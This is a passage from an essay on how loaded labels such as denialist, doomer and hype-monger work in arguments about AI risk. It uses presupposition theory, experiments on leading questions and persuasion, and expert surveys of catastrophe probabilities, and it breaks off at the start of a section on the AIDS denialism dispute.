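# How loaded labels such as denialist, doomer and hype-monger shape disagreement about AI risk

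## What the labels are and what the disagreement about AI is

People disagree about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is and how dangerous it may become, and many have names for the people on the other side. The common ones in English are *denialist* (or *denier*), *doomer* and *hype-monger*. Each is a loaded label, a word that describes a person or view but also carries a judgement or a disputed claim.

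Suppose Ana and Ben have read the same news story about a new AI model. Ana says that anyone who can still shrug at this is a denialist, and Ben replies that he has heard it all before from doomers. Neither has made a claim that later events could prove right or wrong. Ana may think that the model can do a programmer's job, that its successors will kill everyone, or only that the government should pass a law. Ben may reject any or all of these views. They may even agree about the model.

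Words used this way raise two questions. What does a speaker who uses one take for granted? And when experts use them about each other, do the words help resolve the disagreement, or do they entrench it, making each side firmer in its view or moving the two sides further apart? To answer either question, it helps to know what Ana and Ben were conflating.

### Four questions inside one quarrel

What AI can do now is the easiest question to check, because people can test the systems. In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), who sorts public talk about AI into types, cites AI's solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and its discovery of serious security flaws that human experts had missed in widely used software. Given these results, the view that AI is good for nothing is false, but people can still disagree about what it is good for. Morris describes AI's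 current abilities as jagged, meaning that it is strong at some tasks and weak at others in a different pattern from a person. Two people who try the same system on different work can therefore form opposite impressions.

How fast AI will improve is a separate question, and Morris distinguishes how fast the technology advances, how fast people adopt it and how fast it changes their lives. Morris's example is self-driving cars, which have better safety records than human drivers but have spread far more slowly than early predictions because of public distrust, regulation and infrastructure. So a person who says that AI is moving slowly may mean that research is progressing slowly or that places such as hospitals are slow to use it.

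Those are both capability claims, or claims about what AI systems can do or soon will do. A risk claim is about how likely or how severe harm from AI is, such as the chance of a catastrophe. Risk depends on capability but does not follow from it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. In May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work, the figure is 10%. The estimate rises fivefold, but even assuming about as strong a capability claim as anyone makes,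 the median expert still thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely.

A person's answers to the other three questions are a poor guide to what they think should be done. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps that both expect AI to surpass the best human minds, perhaps within years, and that both think humans could not stop such a system once it escaped their control. One camp thinks its makers can keep it under control and concludes that the first country to build it will dominate all the others, so it is best to be first. The other thinks its makers will lose control, and many who fear this want to slow down or stop. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building such systems, and at the AI company Conjecture, so they have a side in the dispute, but their observation holds whichever camp is right.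 In *AI Risks* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders treat extinction as a distraction from present harms but still want tough limits on AI companies and a publicly run alternative to them.

### Superintelligence, extinction risk and P(doom)

*Superintelligence* means a hypothetical AI system whose general cognitive abilities exceed those of humans across most domains. Müller and Spielkamp define it similarly in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, and add that nobody should treat such systems as inevitable. Amadori and colleagues reserve the term for systems that outperform the brightest humans in every domain, or even all of humanity combined. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a system closer to human level.

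*Extinction risk* is the chance that some cause kills every human. *Existential risk* also covers outcomes that people survive but never recover from, such as permanently losing control over their future.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started as something of a joke. People's estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Amadori and colleagues give 0% for Yann LeCun, who, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

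These numbers are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many people who offer them name no time frame. "Doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, at 10–20%, while Amadori and colleagues list him at 50%. The 10–25% given by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, includes deliberate misuse by people. So a gap of thirty points between two experts could be partly a difference in definitions. Müller and Spielkamp object to giving such figures at all, because they are personal judgements about something without precedent and the decimal points make them seem more authoritative than they are. That is a good reason not to treat P(doom) as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to ask for it, since two people who say 2% and 50%, and who specify the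 outcome and the time frame, can at least identify what they disagree about, which Ana and Ben never did.

### Positions and the labels they attract

Morris sorts talk about AI into four types, Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, according to whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad, whether they think it works, and how fast they expect it to move. The grid is useful, but some people fit more than one type. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appear under Hype for their essays about a coming age of abundance. They also appear under Doom because in 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These positions are compatible, since someone can believe that powerful AI will probably be wonderful but might kill everybody.

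Morris places the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna under Denial. Their book *The AI Con* describes AI as a fraud that also does harm, and Morris sees a conflict between calling a technology ineffective and calling it dangerous. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a hiring program that misjudges applicants harms them by working badly. Morris also places the psychologist Gary Marcus under Denial, for holding that the current technical approach will never succeed. But a reader who knew only the word "denial" would guess almost none of what Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He says that AI is already causing harm, that many of its risks are real and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but he rejects the claim that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030.

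The table sets out some of the combinations. It could be longer.

| Position | AI today | Progress | Catastrophe | Labels it attracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and harmful | Works badly | Slow | Unlikely; the harm lies in everyday use | Denialist, Luddite |
| A normal technology | Useful | Slow to spread | Unlikely | Denialist |
| Powerful and safe | Strong | Fast | Unlikely | Booster, hype-monger, risk denier |
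| Powerful and deadly | Strong | Fast | Likely | Doomer, alarmist, hype-monger |
| Powerful and a gamble | Strong | Fast | A real possibility | Hype-monger and doomer, from different critics |
| Weak now, dangerous later | Limited | Slow | Serious in the long run | Denialist and doomer, from different critics |

The table has no column for policy because a person's row doesn't determine which policies they support. Someone in the first row may want to ban the use of AI in hiring and policing, and someone in the fourth may work at an AI company hoping to make the technology safer.

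### Who calls whom what

People who think the evidence is plain use *denialist* and *denier* for those who doubt it, but they differ on what deniers doubt. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, means people who play down the danger. Morris's Denial mainly means thinking that AI hardly works. An investor who expects AI to transform the world and hurt nobody is a denier in Futrelle's sense but belongs under Hype in Morris's. Morris counts Bender and Hanna as deniers, although they warn loudly about harm.

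*Doomer* is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is used mostly by people who find that prospect far-fetched or a distraction, including experts talking about other experts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to fill in a survey of AI researchers because many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Speakers differ on how worried someone must be to count as a doomer. The forum post *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* reserves the word for those who think doom almost certain and calls the less certain "worriers". By that standard Bengio, at 20%, is a worrier, but Schneier and Sanders put him among the "doomsayers".

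*Alarmist* is an older, milder word for much the same people. AI enthusiasts use *Luddite*, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, for people who want to slow AI down or refuse to use it, whatever their reasons.

*Hype-monger* shifts between targets more than the other labels do. Hype means exaggerated claims about a technology, often with the suggestion that someone profits from them, and the obvious targets are companies that sell AI. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) describes "AI hypers" in the industry who present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Green objects to hype because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, whether or not the claims are accurate. AI's makers could therefore be guilty of hype in Green's sense even if AI did everything they promised, so no test of what AI can do would clear them.

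Other critics aim the same charge at people who warn of extinction. Serazio (2026) does so in the business magazine Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Writing from the left in Jacobin, Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth a huge investment. They may well be right about the effect on investors. But a warning can help sales and also be true, so finding out who gains when people believe it is little help in judging whether AI is dangerous.

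A *booster* is someone who promotes AI and waves away its dangers. The word has a place in another forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, which divides the field into doomers, boosters and "realists", the last being people who worry about AI's present harms. On almost every important issue, according to the post, two of the camps line up against the third. Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing very fast. Doomers and realists agree that the boosters play down serious risks, and realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. This explains a good deal of the confusion, since a person's ally on capability may be an opponent on risk. ("Realist" is a loaded label too, of the flattering kind.)

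### What the experts agree on

An expert consensus exists when the great majority of people who study a question agree on the answer. Calling someone a *denialist* presupposes such a consensus, because it suggests that there is an established finding to deny.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, who rated how far they agreed with nine statements. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Neither *doomer* nor *denialist* usefully describes these people. Only about one in ten of the experts Field invited took part, so the percentages could shift with a better sample, but holding both views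 is sensible.

Each side has a favourite figure from the larger surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median answer for the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%; the mean over the next hundred years was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high figures. Dietterich declined to answer this survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for odds of catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 5.1% named hype and 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer. Katja Grace, who leads the other survey, replies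 to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the survey's methods look weaker than they are.

The 5% and the 3% conflict less than the people quoting them suggest. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, and would then name only misinformation when a question allows one answer. Both sets of answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

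The surveys indicate fairly wide agreement that catastrophic risk deserves researchers' attention, but no agreement on how large the risk is. Even a writer trying to be fair to everyone can easily treat its size as settled. Morris, for example, warns that talk of doom may lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but experts disagree about whether the probability is extremely low.

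## How a label can take a disputed claim for granted

Morris's warning about talk of doom was a claim about the public, but its phrasing took for granted the disputed view that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Philosophers and linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. It survives when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Sam quit smoking", "Sam didn't quit smoking" and "Did Sam quit smoking?" all take for granted that Sam used to smoke.

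If *denialist* works like *quit*, two people can argue about whether someone is a denialist without discussing whether there is an established finding to deny. That would help explain why such arguments remain unresolved. But the explanation applies only to labels that work this way, and *denialist*, *doomer* and *hype-monger* work differently from one another.

### From the king of France to common ground

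Bertrand Russell thought in 1905 that the sentence "The king of France is bald" is false, because France has no king. P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On referring* (1950), and the modern theory of presupposition grew out of his reply. In lecture notes on the dispute, Cohen (2008) explains that for Russell the sentence entails, as part of its meaning, that France has a king. For Strawson, a speaker has to pick somebody out before saying anything about him. If there is nobody to pick out, the speaker hasn't called anyone bald, even wrongly, and the sentence is neither true nor false.

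If Russell is right, a listener can correctly answer "No", but if Strawson is right, "No, he isn't" sounds like a claim that the king has hair.

Strawson's account fits some sentences better than others. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional account of descriptions* gives the example "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which is much easier to call false. It adds that people's judgements about such sentences depend heavily on context.

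Robert Stalnaker, in papers from 1973 and 2002, shifted attention from sentences to the people who use them. On his account, a speaker presupposes whatever they treat as common ground, meaning what everyone in the conversation accepts and takes the others to accept. Acceptance in this sense is weaker than belief. As Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) summarise Stalnaker's view in *Presupposition*, a listener need only treat the content as true for the purposes of the conversation. An atheist, for example, can discuss with a priest what God wanted from Job.

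But speakers often presuppose things their listeners have never heard. Someone who apologises for being late because she had to take her cat to the vet presupposes that she has a cat, and nobody finds this strange. Lewis (1979) explained why in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. When a speaker says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. This is accommodation, in which listeners silently accept a new presupposition so that the conversation can go on.

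Lewis compared conversation with baseball, in which a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches, called balls. If he walks after three, he has made a mistake, and the umpire doesn't change the count to four. In conversation, though, the score tends to change to fit what the speaker said. "Even George could win" requires the assumption that George is a weak candidate. Once someone says it, the conversation proceeds on that assumption unless somebody replies "What do you mean, *even* George?" Lewis also saw that each side in a debate may use this to try to get the other to take parts of its case for granted.

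Teaching notes on Lewis in MIT's *Philosophy of Language* ask whether accommodation can only fill a gap in what a listener believes or can also overturn an existing belief. A person who has no idea whether AI experts agree about something might accept what a label implies about it, but the label would have to change the mind of someone who is sure that they don't agree.

### Four possible worlds

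In the formal version of Stalnaker's theory, a possible world is a complete way that things might be, and the common ground corresponds to the set of worlds compatible with everything the parties accept. When someone makes an assertion and nobody objects, the parties discard the worlds in which it is false.

Suppose Ana and Ben are talking about Dana and a claim about AI. They have not discussed whether the evidence establishes the claim or whether Dana rejects it. With two open questions, there are four possibilities.

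| | Dana rejects the claim | Dana does not reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence settles the matter | World 1 | World 2 |
| The evidence does not settle it | World 3 | World 4 |

If Ana says "Dana rejects the claim", she rules out worlds 2 and 4. Worlds 1 and 3 remain, so Ben has learned something about Dana but nothing about the state of the evidence.

Suppose she says "Dana is a denialist" instead, and suppose for now that "denialist" presupposes an established finding. Her sentence then requires a common ground in which the evidence settles the matter. If Ben doesn't object, this presupposition rules out worlds 3 and 4 before the assertion about Dana takes effect. The assertion then rules out world 2, leaving only world 1.

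Let *C* be the starting set of four worlds, *S* the worlds in which the evidence settles the matter, and *R* the worlds in which Dana rejects the claim. The plain sentence narrows *C* to *C* ∩ *R*, while the label narrows it first to *C* ∩ *S* and then to *C* ∩ *S* ∩ *R*.

Ana could have described world 1 openly by saying "The evidence settles the matter, and Dana rejects the claim." If Ben denies that statement, he rules out only world 1, and he can still believe that Dana rejects a claim that really is unsettled, as in world 3. But if he answers "Dana is a denialist" with "No, she isn't", he leaves the presupposition in place, which still excludes worlds 3 and 4. Only world 2 remains, so he has defended Dana by agreeing that the evidence settles the matter and saying that she accepts the claim.

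If world 3 is the actual world, both of them have now ruled it out, and they can keep disagreeing about Dana without reconsidering it.

This toy model leaves out the method that people usually include in the definition of denialism, which is imitating scientific doubt. Real listeners also sometimes partly accept a claim, or forget to decide whether they accept it. "First" and "then" describe the logic of the sentence, and Ben's thoughts may not follow that order. The more serious question is whether *denialist* really has the presupposition that the example gave it.

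### Testing the three labels

Linguists have several tests for presuppositions, the claims a sentence takes for granted, but no agreed theory behind them. Abrusán's *Presuppositions* (2020) opens with the linguist Laurence Horn's remark that in this field "all progress is relative". The basic test is to negate the sentence, or turn it into a question, and check what it still takes for granted. Another test comes from Kai von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004), and Potts, a linguist at Stanford, explains it in a class handout. If someone says that Sam quit smoking, the replies "No, he didn't" and "I doubt it" challenge the claim that he quit, but not that he used to smoke. To challenge that, a listener has to say something like "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that Sam smoked!" If that reply sounds natural, the content it objects to was probably in the background of the sentence. The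 test also picks out other background material, such as the remark in "Mary, who is a linguist, is coming", so passing it is evidence of a presupposition but not proof.

People can use the verb *deny* without presupposing that the denied claim is true. "Dana denies taking the money" can describe a thief or an innocent woman, and it is ordinary to say "Dana denies it, and she's right." The verb *know* does presuppose the truth of the claim that follows it. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, uses the sentence "Fred knows that the earth moves", which people can't normally accept or deny without accepting that the earth moves.

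"Dana is a denialist, and she's right" sounds like a contradiction or a joke, while "Dana denies the risk, and she's right" does not. The noun therefore suggests something the verb doesn't, which is that what Dana denies is well established. This suggestion seems to remain in "Dana isn't a denialist", "Is Dana a denialist?" and "If Dana is a denialist, don't invite her." A natural reply to any of them is "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that anyone had established that!"

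"Dana isn't a denialist, because the question is still open" also sounds fine, which is some evidence against this analysis. It doesn't refute the analysis by itself, since people can also say "The king of France isn't bald, because there is no king of France", which sounds like a correction of what someone else has said. But the sentence about Dana sounds less like a correction. Perhaps the presupposition of *denialist* is a weak one that speakers can easily cancel. Or perhaps the word is more like *bachelor*. "Kim isn't a bachelor" leaves most people with the impression that Kim is a man, but the sentence is true if Kim is a woman. These are judgements about what sounds right, and speakers will differ, so they support only the cautious claim that *denialist* seems to presuppose an established finding.

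When the subject is AI, the label also often leaves unclear which finding is being denied, because writers such as Futrelle and Morris apply it to different views. A listener who goes along with "AI denialist" therefore has to fill in the finding, and different listeners will fill in different ones. The evidence that AI can now do difficult mathematics is overwhelming, but the evidence that it will probably kill everybody is far weaker. A speaker may use the label with only the first claim in mind, which is settled, and a listener may conclude that the second is settled too.

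*Doomer* fails the tests that *denialist* mostly passes. "Dana is a doomer, and she's right" is coherent, so the word doesn't presuppose that the fear is mistaken. "Dana isn't a doomer" means roughly that she doesn't think catastrophe is very likely, and leaves open whether it is. But the word keeps its tone even when negated, since someone who says "Don't worry, Dana isn't a doomer" still sounds dismissive of the people who are.

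*Hype-monger* is different again, because a speaker who calls Dana a hype-monger asserts that she exaggerates rather than taking it for granted. Exaggeration seems to be part of the word's meaning, since "Dana is a hype-monger, and everything she says about AI is accurate" is hard to make sense of. But "Dana isn't a hype-monger" is compatible with there being no exaggeration anywhere, and "Is Dana a hype-monger?" leaves the matter open. Anyone who disagrees that Dana exaggerates can therefore just say no.

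A small change in grammar removes that option. "Dana doesn't believe the hype about AI" and "Has the hype about AI helped her career?" both take for granted that there is hype, meaning exaggeration. *The hype about AI* is a definite description, like *the king of France*. Speakers can do this with any of the labels, by talking about the doomers' panic or the denialists' excuses, whether or not the noun has a presupposition of its own.

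Speakers can take a disputed claim for granted without using a label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many words and constructions that trigger presuppositions, including even emphasis. For example, "HE set me free" takes for granted that somebody set the speaker free. When Ana said that anyone who can *still* shrug at the latest AI model is a denialist, the word *still* also suggested that the shrugging had been going on for a while and should have stopped by now.

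### Contempt and changed definitions

The tone of *doomer* is an example of expressive content, the attitude a word conveys apart from its factual content. In *The Expressive Dimension* (2007), Potts argues that words like *damn* contribute to a separate dimension of meaning. If someone says "That damn dog is on the sofa", the sentence is true as long as the dog is on the sofa. A listener who replies "No, it isn't" denies that the dog is on the sofa but doesn't dispute the speaker's annoyance.

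Expressive content also reflects the speaker's attitude at the moment of speaking. Someone who says "The damn dog was on the sofa last year" is annoyed now about a past event. *Doomer* works in much the same way. In "Dana used to be a doomer", Dana's belief is in the past, but the speaker's disdain is present. However, people who think catastrophe is likely sometimes cheerfully call themselves doomers, without disdain. So *doomer* may convey disdain less consistently than *damn* conveys annoyance.

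Slurs are the most studied words that combine a description of people with contempt for them, and philosophers disagree about how they convey the contempt. Some put it in the literal meaning, so that calling someone a slur says something false about them. Others treat it as a presupposition, and others, following Potts, as expressive. *Doomer* isn't a slur in the usual sense, because it picks people out by an opinion, which they can defend or give up, rather than by something like ethnicity. But it raises the same practical difficulty. Evidence can show that someone called a doomer doesn't hold the opinion, or that the opinion is correct, but it can't show that the contempt is false, because contempt isn't a claim.

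In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described another way to exploit a word's emotional force. A speaker changes what the word describes but keeps its emotional associations, in order to redirect people's feelings. In his well-known example, people admire *culture*, which they take to mean wide reading and good manners. Someone who values imagination more can tell them that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept that definition, they will admire imaginative sensitivity instead.

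Something like this seems to happen with all three labels, although writers may not intend it. *Denialist* is a disgraceful thing to be called because the word describes people who reject well-established findings. Applying it to someone who doubts a forecast carries over the disgrace, even though a forecast isn't an established finding. When writers stretch *doomer* from people who are nearly certain of catastrophe to people who put the probability at 20%, the second group inherits the reputation of the first. In Green's use, *hype* no longer has to mean exaggeration, but it still sounds like an accusation of it.

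If a label's definition has changed, Ana and Ben could agree on every fact, including what Dana believes and how good the evidence is, and still argue about whether she is a denialist. That argument would be about how much disgrace she deserves, whereas a dispute over a presupposition is about a fact, such as whether the evidence settles the matter.

### Do people swallow what a sentence presupposes?

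All of this describes what a cooperative listener would do. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments to find out how actual listeners respond.

Much of the early work concerned eyewitnesses. *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints* (Dodd and Bradshaw, 1980) describes an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus published in 1975. People watched a short film shot from inside a moving car, and some then had to answer the question "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The film showed no school bus, but a week later these people were more likely than others to remember one. Also in 1975, Loftus and Guido Zanni showed viewers a film of a car accident and varied a single word in their questions, asking some about *a* broken headlight and others about *the* broken headlight. Viewers who heard *the* more often reported things that had not been in the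 film.

Giunta and colleagues point out a flaw in the school bus comparison. The other viewers were asked whether they saw a school bus, while the misleading question was about the children, so people might have missed the error because they were thinking about something else. For a fairer comparison, the researchers showed 86 Italian adults a cartoon about a cat in a bathroom, then played them recorded sentences and asked them to answer true, false or don't know. The cartoon had no combs in it, but some participants heard that the cat didn't like the combs, and others heard that there were combs and the cat didn't like them.

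People caught the error less often when the sentence presupposed it. On a scale from −1 for a wrong answer to 1 for a correct one, presupposing the false detail lowered scores by about 0.3. This is a substantial effect, given that the participants had just watched the cartoon and could say that they didn't know. A week later, false events first mentioned in a *when* clause, such as "when the cat scratches its nose", still lowered scores by more than 0.2. The effect at that point for false objects like the combs was weaker and could have been chance. In a follow-up, *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development* (2026), Giunta and colleagues found that seven-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults all accepted falsehoods more readily when a sentence presupposed them.

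The topic of the conversation may matter just as much. In *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection* (2026), 400 people read a short crime report and then judged an informant's answers to a policeman. They were good at spotting a false detail when the policeman had asked about it. When the false detail was in the background, accuracy dropped sharply, and even correct answers took longer. An argument over whether Dana is a denialist has the same structure, since Dana is the topic and the state of the evidence is in the background.

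But people are less likely to accept a presupposition from a source they have reason to distrust. Dodd and Bradshaw showed 106 students slides of a staged collision and then gave them questions, some of which contained false details, such as bushes on a corner where there were none. Two days later they asked directly about four such details. Students whose first questions had contained no false details "remembered" an average of 0.43 of the four. Those who got the misleading questions with no source attached averaged 0.94. Those who were told that the same questions came from the lawyer of the driver who caused the crash averaged 0.54, which was not reliably different from the first group. In a second experiment, 111 high school students read an account of the accident and answered questions about three false details. On average, they accepted 1.11 of the details when the account came from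 a bystander, 0.78 when it came from the guilty driver, and 0.58 when the account did not contain them.

If this carries over to labels, a listener who regards Ana as a campaigner will discount what *denialist* takes for granted, much as the students discounted the bushes the lawyer mentioned. The word would then have the most influence when it comes from someone who looks like a bystander, such as a reporter or a textbook writer. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments concerned bushes on a street corner, which no participant had strong feelings about, and the result may not hold for a subject like the risk of human extinction.

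### Do presuppositions persuade?

Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023) report three German studies of persuasion in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*. In each, people read pairs of sentences and rated how persuasive the message was on a 7-point scale. The second sentence either contained a trigger word or didn't. The first sentence either supported what the trigger presupposed or was neutral about it.

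In the first study, 124 people read advertisements for environmentally friendly products. Some used the word *auch* ("too"), for example to tell readers that they too can replace plastic bottles, which presupposes that other people are doing so. The second study tested *wieder* ("again") in advertisements for medicines, which 83 people read. Neither word made the messages more persuasive overall. But when the first sentence was neutral and readers had to infer the presupposition, *too* raised the persuasiveness rating by 0.23 points and *again* raised it by 0.33. When the first sentence had already supplied the presupposed content, *too* had no advantage and *again* made the message 0.26 points less persuasive.

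In the third study, the closest to politics, 76 participants read statements about equal opportunities attributed to politicians. Some statements used verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as *know*, and others used verbs that don't, such as *claim*. The statements with presupposing verbs scored higher overall, 4.64 against 4.31. The advantage again came entirely from the neutral contexts, where it was 0.59 points. Where the context supported the content, the difference was a negligible 0.05.

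So in all three studies, presupposing something helped only when it was new to the conversation. This fits Lewis's account well, because the gain appears exactly where accommodation has to happen. If the same holds for labels, calling Dana a denialist would be most effective with people who haven't yet heard whether the evidence settles the matter. But the studies leave out the listeners who matter most in a quarrel, those already convinced that the presupposition is false. Thoma and colleagues also expected the effect to be stronger in people who cared more about the topic, but did not find this consistently. They measured how persuasive people thought the messages were, not whether anyone changed their mind.

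Not every study finds that presupposing a claim helps. In *The weight of words* (Peters, Çapar and colleagues, 2025), 200 people read short stories about subjects such as the Nazca lines, the huge drawings in the Peruvian desert, and rated how true various statements were. The stories either asserted a dubious detail or presupposed it. Details presupposed by verbs like *know* and *realize* were about as credible as plain assertions, but details presupposed by words like *again* and *anymore* were clearly less credible. The German result for *again* doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Thoma and colleagues asked about the message as a whole, while Peters and colleagues asked about the presupposed detail itself. The word *again* could make an advertisement more appealing even if readers don't quite believe the detail it presupposes. Peters and colleagues also found that people who knew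 something about a topic were less likely to accept false information about it, whether asserted or presupposed.

### The dispute over shallow processing

Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, argues that people check presuppositions less carefully than assertions. An assertion puts them on guard because it is an open attempt to change what they believe, while a presupposition looks like something they already knew. He says persuaders take advantage of this. In a collection of Italian texts that he and a colleague analysed, passages that conveyed doubtful content implicitly made up 21% of political speeches and 0.08% of university lectures. These figures depend on someone's judgement of which content was doubtful, and doubtful claims are easier to find in a politician's speech than in a chemistry lecture.

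People don't seem to spend less effort on presuppositions, which is a problem for this theory. Lombardi Vallauri acknowledges that recordings of brain activity show more effort for presuppositions than for assertions. In the third study by Thoma and colleagues, people also took longer to read sentences with verbs like *know* when the context was neutral (about 3.8 seconds) than when it had already supplied the content (2.6 seconds). Lombardi Vallauri answers that fitting the new assumption into the conversation uses up effort that would otherwise go into checking it. This could be right, and Thoma and colleagues allow for it, but it makes the theory hard to test because both less effort and more effort would now support it. An experiment would have to measure the checking separately from overall effort.

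The kind of trigger matters too. In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia, Garassino and colleagues had 117 Italians read slightly edited tweets by politicians and then say whether each tweet had contained a certain piece of information. When a tweet asserted outright that the government had approved a subsidy, readers had an estimated 86% chance of being certain they had read this. When the tweet mentioned "the approval" of the subsidy in passing, the chance fell to 54%, as shallow processing would predict. But for the verb *continue*, which presupposes that something was already going on, the figures were 61% for the presupposing tweets and 53% for the explicit ones, so presupposing the information helped slightly if it did anything. Participants were about evenly split on the direction of this effect. The drop seen with "the approval" therefore doesn't happen with presuppositions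 in general.

These experiments tested words such as *the*, *too*, *again*, *know* and *continue*, but not labels for people. An insult such as *denialist* may put listeners on their guard, as the lawyer's name did for Dodd and Bradshaw's students. Or it may draw all their attention to the person insulted, so that they notice the presupposition even less than they would with a word like *too*. Separate research on name-calling has mostly examined how people react to the insult, not what it takes for granted.

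### How to object, and what it costs

If Ben thinks the evidence doesn't settle the matter, replying "No, she isn't" won't be enough, because it leaves the presupposition unchallenged. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Presupposition* explains that a listener can dispute an ordinary implication by saying "That's false", but has to interrupt the conversation to dispute a presupposition. Ben has to stop the conversation about Dana and start one about the evidence, which will take longer and which he may be less prepared to have.

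Objecting to a presupposition also has social drawbacks, and Giunta and colleagues collect several accounts of them. The French linguist Oswald Ducrot wrote that people must accept a speaker's presuppositions if the conversation is to continue. The philosopher Marina Sbisà argues that refusing one undermines the speaker's standing, because it implies that the speaker had no right to take it for granted. Fabrizio Macagno, who studies argumentation, adds that the objector may look naive, as the only person in the room who didn't know. Lombardi Vallauri thinks these drawbacks change how people listen, because people who so rarely object aloud stop bothering to object even in private.

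With *denialist*, questioning the evidence can also make the label seem to fit. If Ben asks whether the evidence about AI is really that strong, he is doing what people expect a denialist to do, and Ana may conclude that he is one, whereas asking whether Sam really smoked doesn't make anyone a smoker. This is a serious defect in a word used in argument, even when the person using it is right about the evidence.

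An easier reply is to ask which finding Dana denies. Asking this doesn't commit Ben to any doubts, and Ana has to specify what her label left out. If she says that Dana denies AI can do difficult mathematics, Ben may well agree that the evidence settles it. If the claim is instead that AI will kill everybody by 2030, they can discuss it as one on which there is no consensus.

The other two labels are easier to answer. Someone who calls Dana a *hype-monger* is asserting that she exaggerates, so Ben can ask which of her claims is exaggerated. If someone calls her a *doomer*, he can describe her view without the contempt by saying, "She thinks there's a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe this century." That doesn't refute the contempt, but it gives people a claim they can dispute.

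None of these replies is available in print. Lewis's rule applies only if nobody objects, but when a reader objects to a headline about AI denialists, neither the writer nor the other readers notice. Her apparent silence doesn't mean she has accepted the presupposition, but it lets the next article use the word in the same way. Some of that article's readers will have accommodated the presupposition, some will have rejected it, and some will never have noticed it.

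## How denialism became a label in the AIDS dispute, 1987 to 2009

*Denialist* became a common word in science during the dispute over whether HIV causes AIDS. HIV does cause AIDS, and by 2000 nobody who looked at all the evidence had good grounds to doubt it. Calling someone a denialist implies that the finding they reject is true, so the label should be justified in this dispute if it ever is.

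The word *denial* had a long history before the AIDS dispute. Sigmund Freud wrote of *Verleugnung*, usually translated as denial or disavowal, meaning a refusal to accept something too painful. People who say that someone is "in denial" are still explaining a belief by a hidden need rather than by reasons. The phrase *Holocaust denial* added an accusation of bad faith. People who claimed that the Nazi genocide of the Jews never happened liked to call themselves revisionists, as though they were doing ordinary history, but historians called them deniers because they ignored or falsified the record. The anthropologist Didier Fassin, who studied AIDS in South Africa, uses *denial* for the observation that someone is rejecting a reality and *denialism* for an ideological position of systematically refusing it.

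### Duesberg and his critics

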